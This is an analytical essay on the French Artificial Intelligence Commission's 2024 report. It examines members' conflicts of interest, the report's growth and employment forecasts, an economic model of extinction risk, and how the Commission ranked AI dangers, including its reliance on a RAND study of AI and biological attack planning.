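The lobbying matters because it took place in the autumn of 2023, while the Commission was at work and European negotiators were arguing over whether the Act should put duties on general-purpose models or only on products built with them. O pressed for lighter rules on models. In November, Mensch argued publicly that the law should regulate products, not the underlying models. The French government, together with Germany and Italy, also resisted binding rules on models.

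The Commission's claim that AI is many tools supports the same policy. If danger comes from how AI is used, regulators should oversee the products, and Mistral can train its models without interference. The argument therefore suits Mistral's commercial interest, but this doesn't show that anyone from Mistral wrote the passage or argued for it in bad faith. Many people with no financial stake hold the same view of regulation.

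The first argument in the panel's defence is that its members had varied backgrounds. When the Hôtel de Matignon announced the panel, Bouverot said it combined French and international experience with knowledge of technology, the economy, society, culture and regulation, and that this mixture would produce good proposals. Salis-Madinier came from a union whose members stood to lose work to AI, and Ryl and Varoquaux came from public research. A panel that excluded everyone who had built a large model would also have known much less about its subject, and in France in 2023 most people with that experience worked for a few companies.

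The executives were also rivals. Google sells closed models, while Meta and Mistral were then giving away the weights of theirs, so they would have disagreed about many things. But if Varoquaux's count is right, technology executives held eight of the fifteen seats and could have formed a "majority consensus" without any academic, union official or campaigner. There is no evidence that they voted as a bloc.

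The Commission stressed that members served in a personal capacity, so Barral did not speak for Google or LeCun for Meta, and neither needed an employer's permission to agree to a sentence. The rule is sensible, but a founder who speaks for himself still has a shareholding in his company. Matignon could have helped readers by mentioning O's link with Mistral, which would have taken half a line.

The complaint about safety researchers is harder to answer. The official list shows no member with a post in AI safety, although Boujemaa worked on the related subject of trust in digital systems. Safety researchers may well have given evidence, but a witness answers questions only once. LeCun was a member and could argue his side of the dispute with Bengio and Hinton at any plenary session. Nobody comparable was there to argue the other side, although Sifakis, another Turing laureate, was available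 in France and had signed the extinction statement in the spring.

### What can an interest show about an argument?

A financial interest doesn't make a claim false. The report was right that the models of early 2024 were not about to end humanity, and it would have been right even if Meta had funded it. Its comparison with railways is a weak argument about extinction, no matter who came up with it. Readers can check arguments like these for themselves, and an author's shareholdings are irrelevant when they do.

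But a reader who can't check a verdict has to ask whether the speaker would have given a different one if the facts were different. Suppose a neutral expert would call the danger remote 90% of the time if it were remote, and 30% of the time if it were serious. Hearing this verdict should triple a reader's odds that the danger is remote. Now suppose an executive would call it remote 100% of the time if it were remote, and 90% of the time if it were serious. The executive's verdict should raise the odds by only a ninth, even if it is sincere. These numbers are invented, but they show why agreement among many experts may be much weaker evidence than the number of experts suggests.

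Calling extinction a "hypothetical" prospect was partly a judgment of this kind, and so was giving it so little space. It is fair to give these judgments somewhat less weight because four members of the Commission had a stake in large models. How much less depends on how much those members influenced the sentences about extinction, which nobody outside the Commission can say.

Interest and background can also affect what a panel leaves out, and omissions are hard for readers to notice. The report omits the survey by Grace and colleagues, for example. Some members may have preferred to leave it out, but it is at least as likely that nobody brought it up, since it was new and none of them specialised in the subject. The lack of a safety researcher on the panel is therefore a more serious fault than the shares. An executive who argues for his company's interests does limited damage when informed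 opponents are present, but without them even a panel acting in good faith can overlook things.

Mensch, in turn, has questioned the motives of those who warn of extreme risk. In February 2026, at the AI summit in New Delhi, he told Le Monde and France Inter that such warnings were "mostly distraction tactics". He called the extreme risks "still science fiction". He argued that the real danger was AI's influence over how people think and vote, and that the companies with the power to exert that influence were the ones talking about catastrophe.

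This is the same type of argument that Pause IA made against him, and it has the same limits. Altman and Amodei do profit if governments believe their products are immensely powerful, which is a reason to discount their word but has no bearing on whether the products are dangerous. The argument also applies less well to Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and to Bengio, who spent his career at a university. The danger Mensch prefers to emphasize also suits his business, because customers who fear American control of information have a good reason to buy from Mistral.

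Varoquaux's views make the simplest commercial explanation less convincing, because he criticises the large technology companies and their preference for ever bigger models, yet still ranks extinction well below other concerns. He is not fully independent, since he supervised Mensch's research, as he says on his opening slide. But he has plainly thought about conflicts of interest. In the same slides he asks his fellow technologists, "Are we the baddies?", shortly after citing Upton Sinclair's remark about how hard it is to make people understand what they are paid not to understand.

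### What the members have done since

LeCun has since left Meta, which offers a rough test of whether the company's interests shaped his opinions. He founded AMI Labs to work on world models. Jean Ponce, a computer scientist who has worked on them with LeCun, explained the idea to a parliamentary hearing in April 2026. An agent learns from its senses how its surroundings behave, so that it can simulate what will happen if a stone falls or a robot moves to the left. It predicts a simplified representation of the scene rather than every detail in the raw data. Ponce said that such models had done some fairly simple robotics tasks but were still a step away from planning well.

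LeCun still believes that language models will not lead to AGI, as Clément Bénesse said in an interview published in February by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2026). This is some evidence that Meta's interests did not produce his opinion, particularly as Meta had spent heavily on language models. But he now runs a company whose appeal to investors depends on those models being a dead end, which weakens that evidence.

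His forecast has done badly, and Bengio's has held up better so far. In evidence for a 2024 parliamentary report, he suggested that progress would slow sharply in the coming years, as digging does when it hits granite. Bengio thought AGI might come very soon. In *Où va l'IA* (2026), the record of the April hearing before Opecst, parliament's office for science and technology, the deputy Alexandre Sabatou recalled the two predictions and observed that most tests showed exponential progress. Patrick Pérez, who heads the Paris AI laboratory Kyutai, told him that in a year language models had gone from primary school level to university level in some fields. The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 also suggests that progress has not slowed sharply.

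This removes one of LeCun's reassurances, that human-level AI was too distant to be worth a debate about extinction. It does not refute his view on control, which is a separate question from speed. But his own research on world models also raises a safety concern, because a machine that simulates the results of its actions and picks the best plan is close to what safety researchers have always worried about. If world models succeed, safety will depend heavily on whether engineers can write objectives and guardrails that match what people intend, and nobody has yet shown how to do that for a system smarter than its designers.

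In May 2026 Mensch told a parliamentary inquiry that his company, Mistral, had 1,000 employees, a valuation of €12 billion and a target of €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year. The deputy Philippe Latombe asked him whether Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, was as powerful as people said. Mensch, who was under oath, replied that one American competitor was very good at "marketing de la peur", or selling through fear. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch* (2026) records him saying that models' ability to find and exploit software weaknesses had been rising steadily and predictably at every company for six months. He added that Mistral's own models could find all the weaknesses credited to Mythos.

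If Mensch was right, Mythos was less special than its reputation, but that would still be worrying, because several companies in several countries would already have a tool for attacking computers and no single developer could keep it out of circulation. He drew the commercial and military conclusion that France could not let Mythos scan its army's code and needed to control such technology itself. He also called AI in autonomous military systems indispensable for deterrence. He therefore treated the capability as serious enough for national defence while describing a rival's warnings about it as marketing. These positions are compatible if he objects only to the exaggeration.

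Mensch was more candid about human control than the report had been. He said Mistral kept people in the loop for important decisions and had about ten designers working on how people and machines interact. But he admitted this was difficult, because people are a little lazy and think less as the machine does more for them. Control could weaken in this way without any machine rebelling. This is also a problem for the Commission's reliance on vigilance, since a tired employee may approve whatever the screen proposes. Mensch's remedy was to design software that keeps the user alert. He has also been willing to discuss the wider dangers with Hinton, a leading pessimist. Ifri's *AI and Systemic Risks* announces a dialogue between the two on threats such as the vulnerability of critical infrastructure.

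Aghion, the report's co-chair, shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for his work on how innovation drives growth. Tisné went on to lead Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI that came out of the Paris summit. Neither the prize nor the appointment is evidence of what the two men think about extinction risk.

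## How did the economists' view of growth and jobs shape the report?

The chapters on growth and employment (pages 32 to 45 of the English version) are the part of the report closest to Aghion's research. With the Canadian economist Peter Howitt, he built a mathematical model of creative destruction, the process in which firms with better products displace older ones. In this model, growth comes from successive innovators who build on earlier work and later lose their place to others. An economist who starts from this model will want to know how much a new technology adds to output and whether the first firms to succeed with it can keep newcomers out. The Commission quantified AI's effects on growth and jobs, but not the risk of extinction.

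### The growth forecast

The Commission began with studies of individual workplaces. At one American company, customer service staff with an AI assistant became 14% more productive in the first month and about 25% more productive after a few months. Results like this are weak evidence about a whole economy, so the Commission looked at history and assumed that AI would raise productivity as much as an earlier technology had.

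Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, a note published three months after the report, show where the figures come from. European labour productivity grew by 1.8% a year from 1899 to 1913 and by 3.1% from 1921 to 1932, when factories were adopting electric motors. The difference is 1.3 percentage points. In the United States, growth rose from 1.4% a year in 1984–1995 to 2.2% in 1996–2007, as digital technology spread, which is a gain of 0.8 points. The Commission added each gain to the 1.35% a year at which it expected the French economy to grow anyway. Starting from a GDP of about €2,800 billion, ten years of compounding gives these results:

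| Scenario | Growth per year | GDP after ten years | Extra GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain from AI | 1.35% | €3,202 billion | – |
| AI matches digital technology | 2.15% | €3,464 billion | €262 billion |
| AI matches electricity | 2.65% | €3,637 billion | €435 billion |

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission published a range of €250 billion to €420 billion for 2034, and calculating from a starting GDP of €2,700 billion gives almost exactly the same range. The Commission was less careful two pages later, where it refers to "the €500 billion" as if it had just presented that figure, and in its summary, where it says growth could double. That is roughly true only if AI matches electricity's effect on growth.

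Aghion and Bunel's method attributes the whole acceleration in growth to a single technology. They left out 1914–1920 to avoid the effects of the First World War, but postwar rebuilding also raised French growth well into the 1920s. The digital figure comes from the United States, and the Commission complained that France had benefited little from digital technology. The range is therefore better read as what France could gain if it adopted AI as well as the leaders adopted earlier inventions.

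The forecast also depends on when the gains arrive. Early electrified factories kept the layout of water mills, with machines crowded along one central drive shaft. The large gains came only when each machine had its own motor and managers could rearrange the floor. The Commission expected a shorter delay with generative AI because companies can deploy it much more easily.

This extra growth is temporary. Once every company uses AI, growth falls back to 1.35%, although the economy stays 8% to 14% larger than it would have been. Only automating the production of ideas would raise the growth rate permanently. The Commission compared this effect to that of calculus and the microscope, which kept leading to discoveries long after they were invented.

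### An estimate ten times lower

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize later in 2024, made a much lower estimate, that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Aghion and Bunel replied using his formula, which multiplies four quantities. They kept his figure for labour's share of the value produced and changed the other three.

| Quantity | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
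|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved on each task | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value | 57% | 57% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Acemoglu's figure would mean about €22 billion of extra GDP for France after ten years, and Aghion and Bunel's would mean about €220 billion. Both are below the Commission's range.

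Aghion and Bunel's best argument concerns the second row. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision that used the prices of the time, and a ten-year forecast should allow for computing getting cheaper. If costs keep falling by 22% a year, as they had been, using AI would be cost-effective for about half of the tasks within ten years. The change to the first row affects the result most but has less support. The 60% comes from a study that counted tasks rather than their share of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assumed the two would be similar. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year when they chose low or high values throughout, and they said this range showed how uncertain the whole exercise was.

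Productivity figures from 2025 and 2026 cannot settle the dispute. The two sides differ by about 0.6 points a year, and national productivity often moves by more than that for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Jobs before and after ChatGPT

The Commission expected AI to be "generally favorable to employment". It based this partly on its own analysis of a yearly survey by Insee, the French statistics office. Among companies that did not use AI in 2018, it compared the 321 that had adopted it by 2020 with the 897 that had not. Employment had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand, then grew faster in the companies with AI, mostly because they created new jobs. But companies that used AI for marketing or administration cut mid-level administrative and commercial staff relative to the others.

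This comparison can't show what happens to total employment. The Commission pointed out that a company that adopts AI may grow by taking customers from a rival that then lays people off. The companies that bought AI may also have already been planning to expand.

A bigger problem is that the employment figures stop in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The AI in the survey mostly sorted, predicted or recognised things, and could not draft a contract or write a program. The Commission conceded this and said generative AI might reduce the number of doctors, lawyers, teachers or journalists. The early studies it cited on generative AI had mixed results. Customer service staff with an AI assistant were less likely to quit, but American freelancers on one online platform lost work and income after ChatGPT's launch.

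The rest of the evidence came from studies of tasks. The claim that AI could directly replace only 5% of jobs follows a study by the International Labour Organization (ILO), which estimated that 5.1% of jobs were at high risk of automation and that AI would mainly assist workers in another 13.4%. In France, where about 30 million people work, 5% is around 1.5 million jobs. The Commission also cited an International Monetary Fund study in which 60% of jobs were highly exposed to AI and about half of those, or 30% of all jobs, had a high potential for automation. That share is six times the 5% figure the Commission put at the top of its chapter.

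Aghion and Bunel used the 60% figure to estimate growth, rather than the ILO's total of 18.5%. With the ILO's figure, their formula gives a gain of about 0.21 points a year instead of 0.68. The choices are compatible, because AI can speed up a task without eliminating anyone's job, but both times they are the optimistic option.

In a box on what it considered a false alarm, the Commission criticized a 2013 study that found automation threatened 47% of American jobs within "ten to twenty years". Ten years on, the Commission wrote, "we have to admit that this prediction was wrong". Its criticisms of the method are good, especially that the study confused exposure to automation with replacement by it. But half of the forecast period was still to come. The Commission then said that catastrophic forecasts about the end of work were no more credible than earlier ones. It treated fears of AI in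 general similarly.

In August 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced a revised version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of American employment. It found no widespread displacement, but the employment gap it attributes to AI had widened to 19% for young workers. This supports the Commission's view of the total number of jobs but counts against its hope that generative AI might reduce inequality within companies. The Commission based that hope on the customer service study, in which the least experienced staff gained most from AI, but beginners can't benefit in this way if companies stop hiring them.

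Economists still disagree about how AI will affect jobs. According to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight of 16 leading economists in a June Wall Street Journal survey expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains. The Commission's claim that AI won't reduce total employment fits the views of eleven, but only three shared its expectation of an increase.

### One more general-purpose technology

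Less than four weeks after delivering the report, Aghion spoke at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. His slides, *Economic Impacts of AI* (2024), list one hope, "a growth upsurge", and one fear, "mass unemployment". Economists call steam power, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies because they spread through every sector, and Aghion includes AI among them. *Nobel Laureate Aghion steps into the ring*, by Lin, quotes him as calling AI "the fourth big industrial revolution".

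This classification suggests which dangers to expect from AI. Earlier general-purpose technologies put people out of work, enriched some companies and regions at others' expense, and left slow adopters behind. If AI is another one, the main question is who captures the gains, which is why the Commission gave so much attention to competition policy. Its chart of growth scenarios has four lines, and the lowest is France without AI. The only loss the chart shows is therefore the growth France would miss by not using AI.

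This was a reasonable way to forecast GDP, since growth economists don't include human extinction in ten-year projections. But it meant that the most quantitative part of the report could not have shown the danger described in the extinction statement, however large it was.

Other economists have since questioned whether earlier technologies are a good guide to AI's effects. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement saying that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Anton Korinek, one of its organisers, said in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that steam, electricity and computers had given societies decades to adapt, whereas "AI may give us only a few years". Korinek was on leave at Anthropic, which has an interest in people believing this. LeCun also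 signed, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking*.

Acemoglu expected little growth from AI but still thought it dangerous for workers. He also signed the warning, because he thought the pursuit of AGI amounts to a plan to push people out of meaningful work, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution, also quoted by Axios, argued against the signatories by citing past technologies, as the Commission had. He was glad that no policymaker had tried to steer the steam engine, and he thought those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it.

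### From explosive growth to extinction

Several years before the report, Aghion considered a much stranger future in a paper with Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), first circulated in 2017, examines what would happen to growth if AI took over more and more of the work, including research. It discusses "singularities," in which growth speeds up without limit, and "superintelligence" as economic possibilities.

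A simplified equation shows the condition for this. Let A be the stock of ideas, and suppose machines produce new ideas at a rate of A^(1+φ). If φ is zero, the stock grows by a steady percentage each year. If φ is above zero, the percentage growth rate rises as ideas accumulate, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. If φ is below zero, ideas get harder to find and growth slows. Nobody knows the value of φ for an economy in which machines do the research.

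Aghion and his co-authors also stressed the economist William Baumol's idea that growth may be limited less by what people do well than by what is "essential and yet hard to improve". If AI makes calculation almost free but a clinical trial still takes five years, trials will limit how fast medicine advances. This is a good argument against expecting infinite output, and it probably helps explain why Aghion's forecasts are so moderate. It is a weaker argument against extinction risk, since a dangerous system would not need to improve every sector.

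Charles Jones later took up the danger himself in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that appeared four months before the Commission's report. He asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for growth. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024.

The set-up is deliberately simple. Suppose that advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year (g), and that each year of using it carries a 1% risk of ending humanity (δ). People choose how many years, T, to use it. Consumption per person rises to e^(gT) times its present level, and the chance of survival falls to e^(−δT). They should continue for as long as another year of growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. This means stopping when

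v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is now roughly 6. With these figures g/δ is 10, and people should use the AI until they are rich enough for v to reach 10.

How rich people should become before stopping depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the first case Jones considers, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The value of life then rises slowly, so people should stop only once consumption has grown 55-fold. This takes 40 years, during which humanity runs a one-in-three risk of extinction. In the second case, extra consumption loses its value faster, so people should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

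The second answer is much more cautious because it assumes well-being has a ceiling. Well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. It is therefore 6 now, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. People should then refuse any gamble with more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction, however large the possible gain. The first answer assumes no ceiling, so a large enough gain can justify almost any risk.

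If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop at once in both cases. Jones says these risk figures are "completely made up", so his results are a guide to what matters rather than a recommendation. He found an important exception when AI helps people live longer, because its benefits are then in the same units as its risks and can justify much more danger.

The Commission made no calculation of this kind, but its figures allow a crude one. With v at 6, extra growth of 0.8 to 1.3 points a year would justify an annual extinction risk of at most 0.13% to 0.22%, or about 1.3% to 2.1% over ten years. The median researcher in the survey by Grace and colleagues put the risk from AI at 5%. The survey question had no deadline, so much of that risk could fall after 2034, and the two numbers are not directly comparable. They are still close enough that nobody could assume the growth was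 worth the risk without checking.

There are two good reasons why the Commission might have left this out. First, Jones's model describes a choice for humanity as a whole, but France can't decide how long the world uses advanced AI. If France had stopped alone, it would have lost the growth and kept nearly all the risk. Second, AI that adds only one percentage point to growth is probably too weak to kill everyone. Jones argues that the scenarios with enormous gains are also the most likely to be dangerous.

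But the Commission's permanent effect is one of those high-gain scenarios, and the Commission charted its benefits without weighing its dangers. Jones covers both growth and danger in an October 2025 talk. Its outline, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), starts with the models he developed with Aghion and ends with "Catastrophic risks from A.I.?". It also lists a new paper on how much to spend on reducing existential risk.

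### What Aghion has said since

Aghion has become more confident about growth. Zhao Guangli (2026) reported in *China Science Daily* that, at a conference in September 2026, Aghion called 0.68 points a year a lower bound and added at least 0.4 points for AI's help in producing new ideas. The total is about 1.08 points. He thus put a number on the effect the Commission had called impossible to quantify.

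The danger he stresses most is still a lack of competition. A month after his Nobel prize was announced, he told the Financial Times that he was optimistic because AI automates the production of ideas. But he warned that big technology companies could discourage new firms from entering the market, as they had after the internet boom. "In that sense, I'm not that optimistic," he said (Johnston, 2025, *Macron's legacy will be better than people think*).

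During 2026 Aghion spoke more about people who lose their jobs. WBJ's *Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion* (2026) reported in May that he thought AI could provoke a social rebellion and feed populism if governments did not support workers. His remarks on jobs can sound inconsistent. In mid-June he denied that automation had destroyed jobs, according to Ara's *The Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion assures that AI will bring one percentage* (2026). Five days later, in an interview with the same newspaper, *Philippe Aghion* (2026), he said that AI "already destroys them" but also creates them. He presumably meant the net effect the first time and individual jobs the second. He proposes the Danish system, in which people who lose their job receive up to 90% of their salary while the state retrains them.

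Howitt, who shared the prize, is a little more worried. Khaleej Times' *Job-destroying potential* (2025) reported that he wanted governments to regulate AI because of the jobs it might eliminate. In the Nobel Prize Outreach podcast *They showed how new technology can drive sustained growth*, he said that new technologies had always eventually created new occupations, but that no theorem in economics proves they must.

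At the September conference, Aghion also raised a danger that the Commission hardly discussed. He said careless use of AI in schools could produce a generation that cannot calculate for themselves or concentrate when reading. He wants pupils to do part of their learning without AI.

In December 2025 Aghion gave a lecture in Lucca called "Should we fear AI?", almost the same question the Commission had put in its report. The summary by IMT School for Advanced Studies Lucca, *Nobel Prize winner Aghion speaks at IMT on AI* (2025), is about growth, employment and the policies AI needs. Neither extinction nor loss of control comes up in his long interviews with the Financial Times and Ara. In November 2026 he asked the EU to help new companies enter the AI market, loosen its limits on state aid and protect workers better, according to Euronews' *Europe must embrace AI's 'creative destruction',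 Nobel economist says* (2026).

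## Which dangers did the report rank above extinction, and has the ranking held up?

The Commission sorted the dangers into three categories (page 30 of the English version) but did not publish a ranking. It discussed some for many pages and others for a sentence, and proposed funding to address a few. The order below is an inference from how much space the Commission gave each danger, how strongly it worded its concern, and what it recommended in response.

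By these measures, the Commission worried most about France and Europe falling behind the United States and China, and second most about a few companies and countries controlling AI. Disinformation, energy use and bias ranked some way below those. Extinction ranked lower still, close to biological weapons and cyberattacks, which the Commission thought AI had done little to worsen.

### Three categories of risk

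The French Artificial Intelligence Commission called the first category "risks of imperfection". Many AI systems work with probabilities, so they can be wrong even when everyone uses them in good faith. One may draw a car without doors, and an American lawyer relied on ChatGPT for court cases that turned out not to exist. Malicious use covers people who intend harm, and systemic risks threaten society as a whole. The Commission's diagram lists 18 items:

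| Imperfection | Malicious use | Systemic |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and stereotypes | Cybercrime | Concentration of power |
| Violation of privacy | Cyberterrorism | Disruption of the labour market |
| Illegal or harmful content | Biosecurity | Weakening of cultural and linguistic diversity |
| Violation of intellectual property | Mass surveillance | Cultural and normative diversity |
| Accidents | Disinformation | Electricity use and greenhouse gases |
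| Misinformation | | Systemic accident |
| | | Critical emergent behaviour |

Misinformation and disinformation are in different columns because people spread false content by mistake in the first case and deliberately in the second. The two items on cultural diversity overlap. Varoquaux's later slides have a shorter list of 14 items, which omits both kinds of accident.

The diagram groups dangers by where they come from and doesn't show how likely or how bad each one is. The grouping can still affect what people do about a danger. Critical emergent behaviour, the item closest to loss of control, is in the same column as jobs and electricity, which governments handle through economic policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control as a malfunction, which would put it in the first column, where the natural response is to test systems before anyone uses them.

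The Commission's budget and page numbers give a rough order:

| Danger | Main pages | Recommendations and cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Falling behind | 9–11, 37–38, 54–55, 84–109 | Nos. 12 to 20, about €16 billion |
| Concentration | 11, 56–58, 120–121 | Nos. 4 and 25, no cost |
| Disinformation | 52–53 | Part of no. 21, €60 million |
| Energy use | 59–60 | No. 5, €100 million |
| Bias | 30, 54, 116 | Part of no. 24, €15 million |
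| Extinction and loss of control | 29, 31 | Part of nos. 22 to 24, €320 million |

A ranking by cost alone would put market concentration last, but competition rules cost little to write, and the Commission returned to the subject repeatedly. The €320 million makes extinction risk look better funded than it is, because most of the money is for international bodies with many other tasks.

### The fear of national decline

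The Commission used its strongest language about falling behind. It warned of a "historic downgrade" and called the effort to catch up a race against time. Only 10 of the 100 largest technology companies at the end of 2023 were European. In 2022, venture capital funds put $2.8 billion into French AI and $56.8 billion into American AI. The Commission also worried about trade, expecting more French wealth to go abroad if everyone in the country used foreign AI. France's digital deficit in 2019 was at least €22 billion, compared with a total trade deficit of €23 billion.

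The Commission estimated that the investment gap shrinks to three or four times after allowing for the size of the two economies. At market exchange rates, the American economy was about nine times as large as the French one in 2022, which makes the adjusted gap a little over twofold. The Commission's higher figure probably comes from adjusting for lower French prices, but French start-ups pay world prices for chips.

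China is the Commission's main historical example. In the mid-17th century, Chinese income per head was only 10% to 20% below that of Britain or France. According to the Commission, the Ming and Qing dynasties then opposed foreign trade because they feared new technologies, and even ordered people on the southern coast to move 18 miles inland. Two centuries later, China's income per head was a fifth of the European level, and by 1900 it was a tenth. Foreign powers imposed unequal treaties on the weakened empire.

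This is a poor guide to what might happen to France. The Qing cleared the coast from 1661 to cut off supplies to Zheng Chenggong, a Ming loyalist whose fleet depended on coastal trade, and reopened the ports in 1684 after defeating his heirs. Fear of technology played little part. Most of the later gap opened because Europe industrialised, and historians still disagree about how much coal, colonies, wages and institutions contributed. Nobody in the French debate proposed isolation, and the pause letter proposed only a short halt by all the main developers.

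The Commission also applied a looser standard of proof to France's decline than to extinction. It set extinction aside as hypothetical, but its warning that France would decline if it adopted AI slowly was also a forecast. The best defence is that countries have often fallen behind, whereas humanity has never died out, and that a French government has far more control over French adoption than over what happens in Californian laboratories. These are good reasons to spend more money on competitiveness, but they have no bearing on how likely extinction is.

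The fear of decline has lasted. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised its American rivals, the prime minister wrote in his foreword to the Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l’IA* (2025) that France and Europe could not let themselves be left behind. DeepSeek confirmed the Commission's remark that other countries could still catch up with America, although the country that did so was China. At the end of 2026 the strongest public models are American and the best open ones are Chinese, so the Commission was right that Europe would struggle to lead. Whether this will make France poor is less certain. Countries gained a great deal from electricity without building their own generators, and the Commission itself wanted France to use foreign AI while it developed alternatives.

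### Who controls AI?

The Commission had better evidence on market concentration. One American company held 80% of the world market for designing graphics processors, the chips that train large models. Three American cloud companies had captured 80% of the growth in French spending on public cloud services in 2021. The leading makers of large models already had ties to these cloud companies, OpenAI to Microsoft and Anthropic to Amazon and Google.

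The report's economic argument, which is Aghion's, is that big technology companies discourage newcomers. This took years after the internet boom, but with AI these companies are dominant from the start. The Commission therefore wanted regulators to consider a company's possible future market share, and to act before a merger rather than after.

The political argument is that if French companies and ministries rely on a few foreign suppliers, those suppliers' governments gain influence over France whenever relations become strained. On page 85, the Commission gave the example of President Biden's October 2023 executive order, under which American cloud providers would have to tell their government when foreign customers trained very large models that might be useful for malicious hacking. The Commission saw the order as reinforcing "American domination" and making economic spying easier.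 A safety researcher might also reasonably see it as an early form of the oversight that advanced AI needs, but the Commission did not mention this reading. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The concern about monopolies has held up well for chips and cloud computing, but less well for models, because Mistral and several Chinese companies now publish strong ones that anyone can run. The Commission also did not fully address how fighting monopolies conflicts with safety. When few companies can build the most powerful systems, governments have few companies to inspect. Spreading the technology weakens monopolies, but it also gives more people access to whatever dangerous abilities a model has.

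### Disinformation, energy and bias

The Commission's argument about disinformation was as much economic as political. Websites full of AI text take readers and income from professional journalists, sometimes by copying their articles. Later models are then trained on poorer material, which lowers the quality of information further. The Commission expected large media groups to sell reliable news to those who could pay, while everyone else was left with mediocre text. It also admitted that AI labels are an imperfect remedy, because people find labeled content less credible.

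The Commission stated that open models reduce the cost of producing disinformation by 70%. Micah Musser's 2023 study, which the Commission cites, gives 70% as an upper limit for a highly reliable model, and only for the cost of writing the content. Getting people to read and believe propaganda is usually harder than writing it. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute counted only 27 pieces of AI content that went viral during the British, French and European elections of 2024, and found no clear sign that they had changed a result.

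The worry about journalism has held up better. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on a search result in 8% of Google searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that didn't. Newspapers that rely on visitors for income lose some of it when fewer people click through, even if every summary is accurate.

The Commission overestimated how much energy use would limit these summaries. It reported that a search with AI used ten times as much energy as an ordinary one, and found it hard to imagine Google offering AI search to its five billion users. Two months later, Google began to roll out AI summaries to the American public, and by July 2025 they reached more than two billion people a month. The Commission expected efficiency to improve, but underestimated how fast. Google reported in August 2025 that the energy used by a typical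 text request to its Gemini model had fallen 33-fold in a year.

The Commission also cited an estimate that AI might use 85 to 134 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2027, about as much as Argentina or Sweden, and sensibly advised caution with the figure. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. The problem is real and will grow, but people can measure it and build cleaner power stations. It seems very unlikely to become a catastrophe on the scale of those the Commission ranked lower.

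An AI system is biased when it treats or represents some groups worse than others, usually because of its training data. The Commission called for careful evaluation in health care and policing. It also gave a cultural example: French people credit Clément Ader with the first aeroplane flight, but ChatGPT's answer is the Wright brothers, and 93% of the training data for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was in English.

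Varoquaux cites a much graver case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm to select claims for checking and wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Some families lost their homes. This kind of harm is the best documented on the Commission's list and probably the strongest reason to put present failures ahead of hypothetical ones.

### One study on biological weapons, and what followed

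The Commission wrote that generative AI did not seem to make physical, chemical or biological weapons any easier to produce than an online search did (p. 30). Its only source for this was *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study from the American research institute RAND in which researchers played the part of malicious groups and planned an attack on paper.

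Mouton and colleagues wrote four scenarios and gave each one to three of the twelve main teams. Each team had three people, who could each work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two could also use one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Eight experts, half in biology and half in security, marked the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). A plan's overall score was the square root of its biological mark times its operational mark. A plan with marks of 9 and 1 therefore scored 3 instead of the simple average of 5, because good logistics can't make a plan work if its biology is impossible.

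Teams with a model scored 3.30 on average and teams without one scored 3.52, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to use. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not meaningfully help with planning such an attack. They also pointed out that terrorists had used biological weapons in only 36 of about 210,000 recorded attacks over 50 years, and that the median death toll in those 36 was zero.

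This was some of the best evidence available in early 2024, and a trial that OpenAI published that January had a similar result. In that trial of 100 participants, access to GPT-4 brought a small improvement that was not statistically significant. The Commission fairly summarized what researchers then knew about whether AI helped people plan a biological attack.

But the Commission's sentence went further than the study could support. Mouton and colleagues did not test chemical or physical weapons, or any laboratory work. Twelve teams is a very small sample, and the published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better, so a modest benefit was still possible. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, which sent its users back to the internet. Mouton and colleagues also said that they had not measured how far the models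 were from being useful, and that it would be prudent to monitor new ones, a warning the Commission left out.

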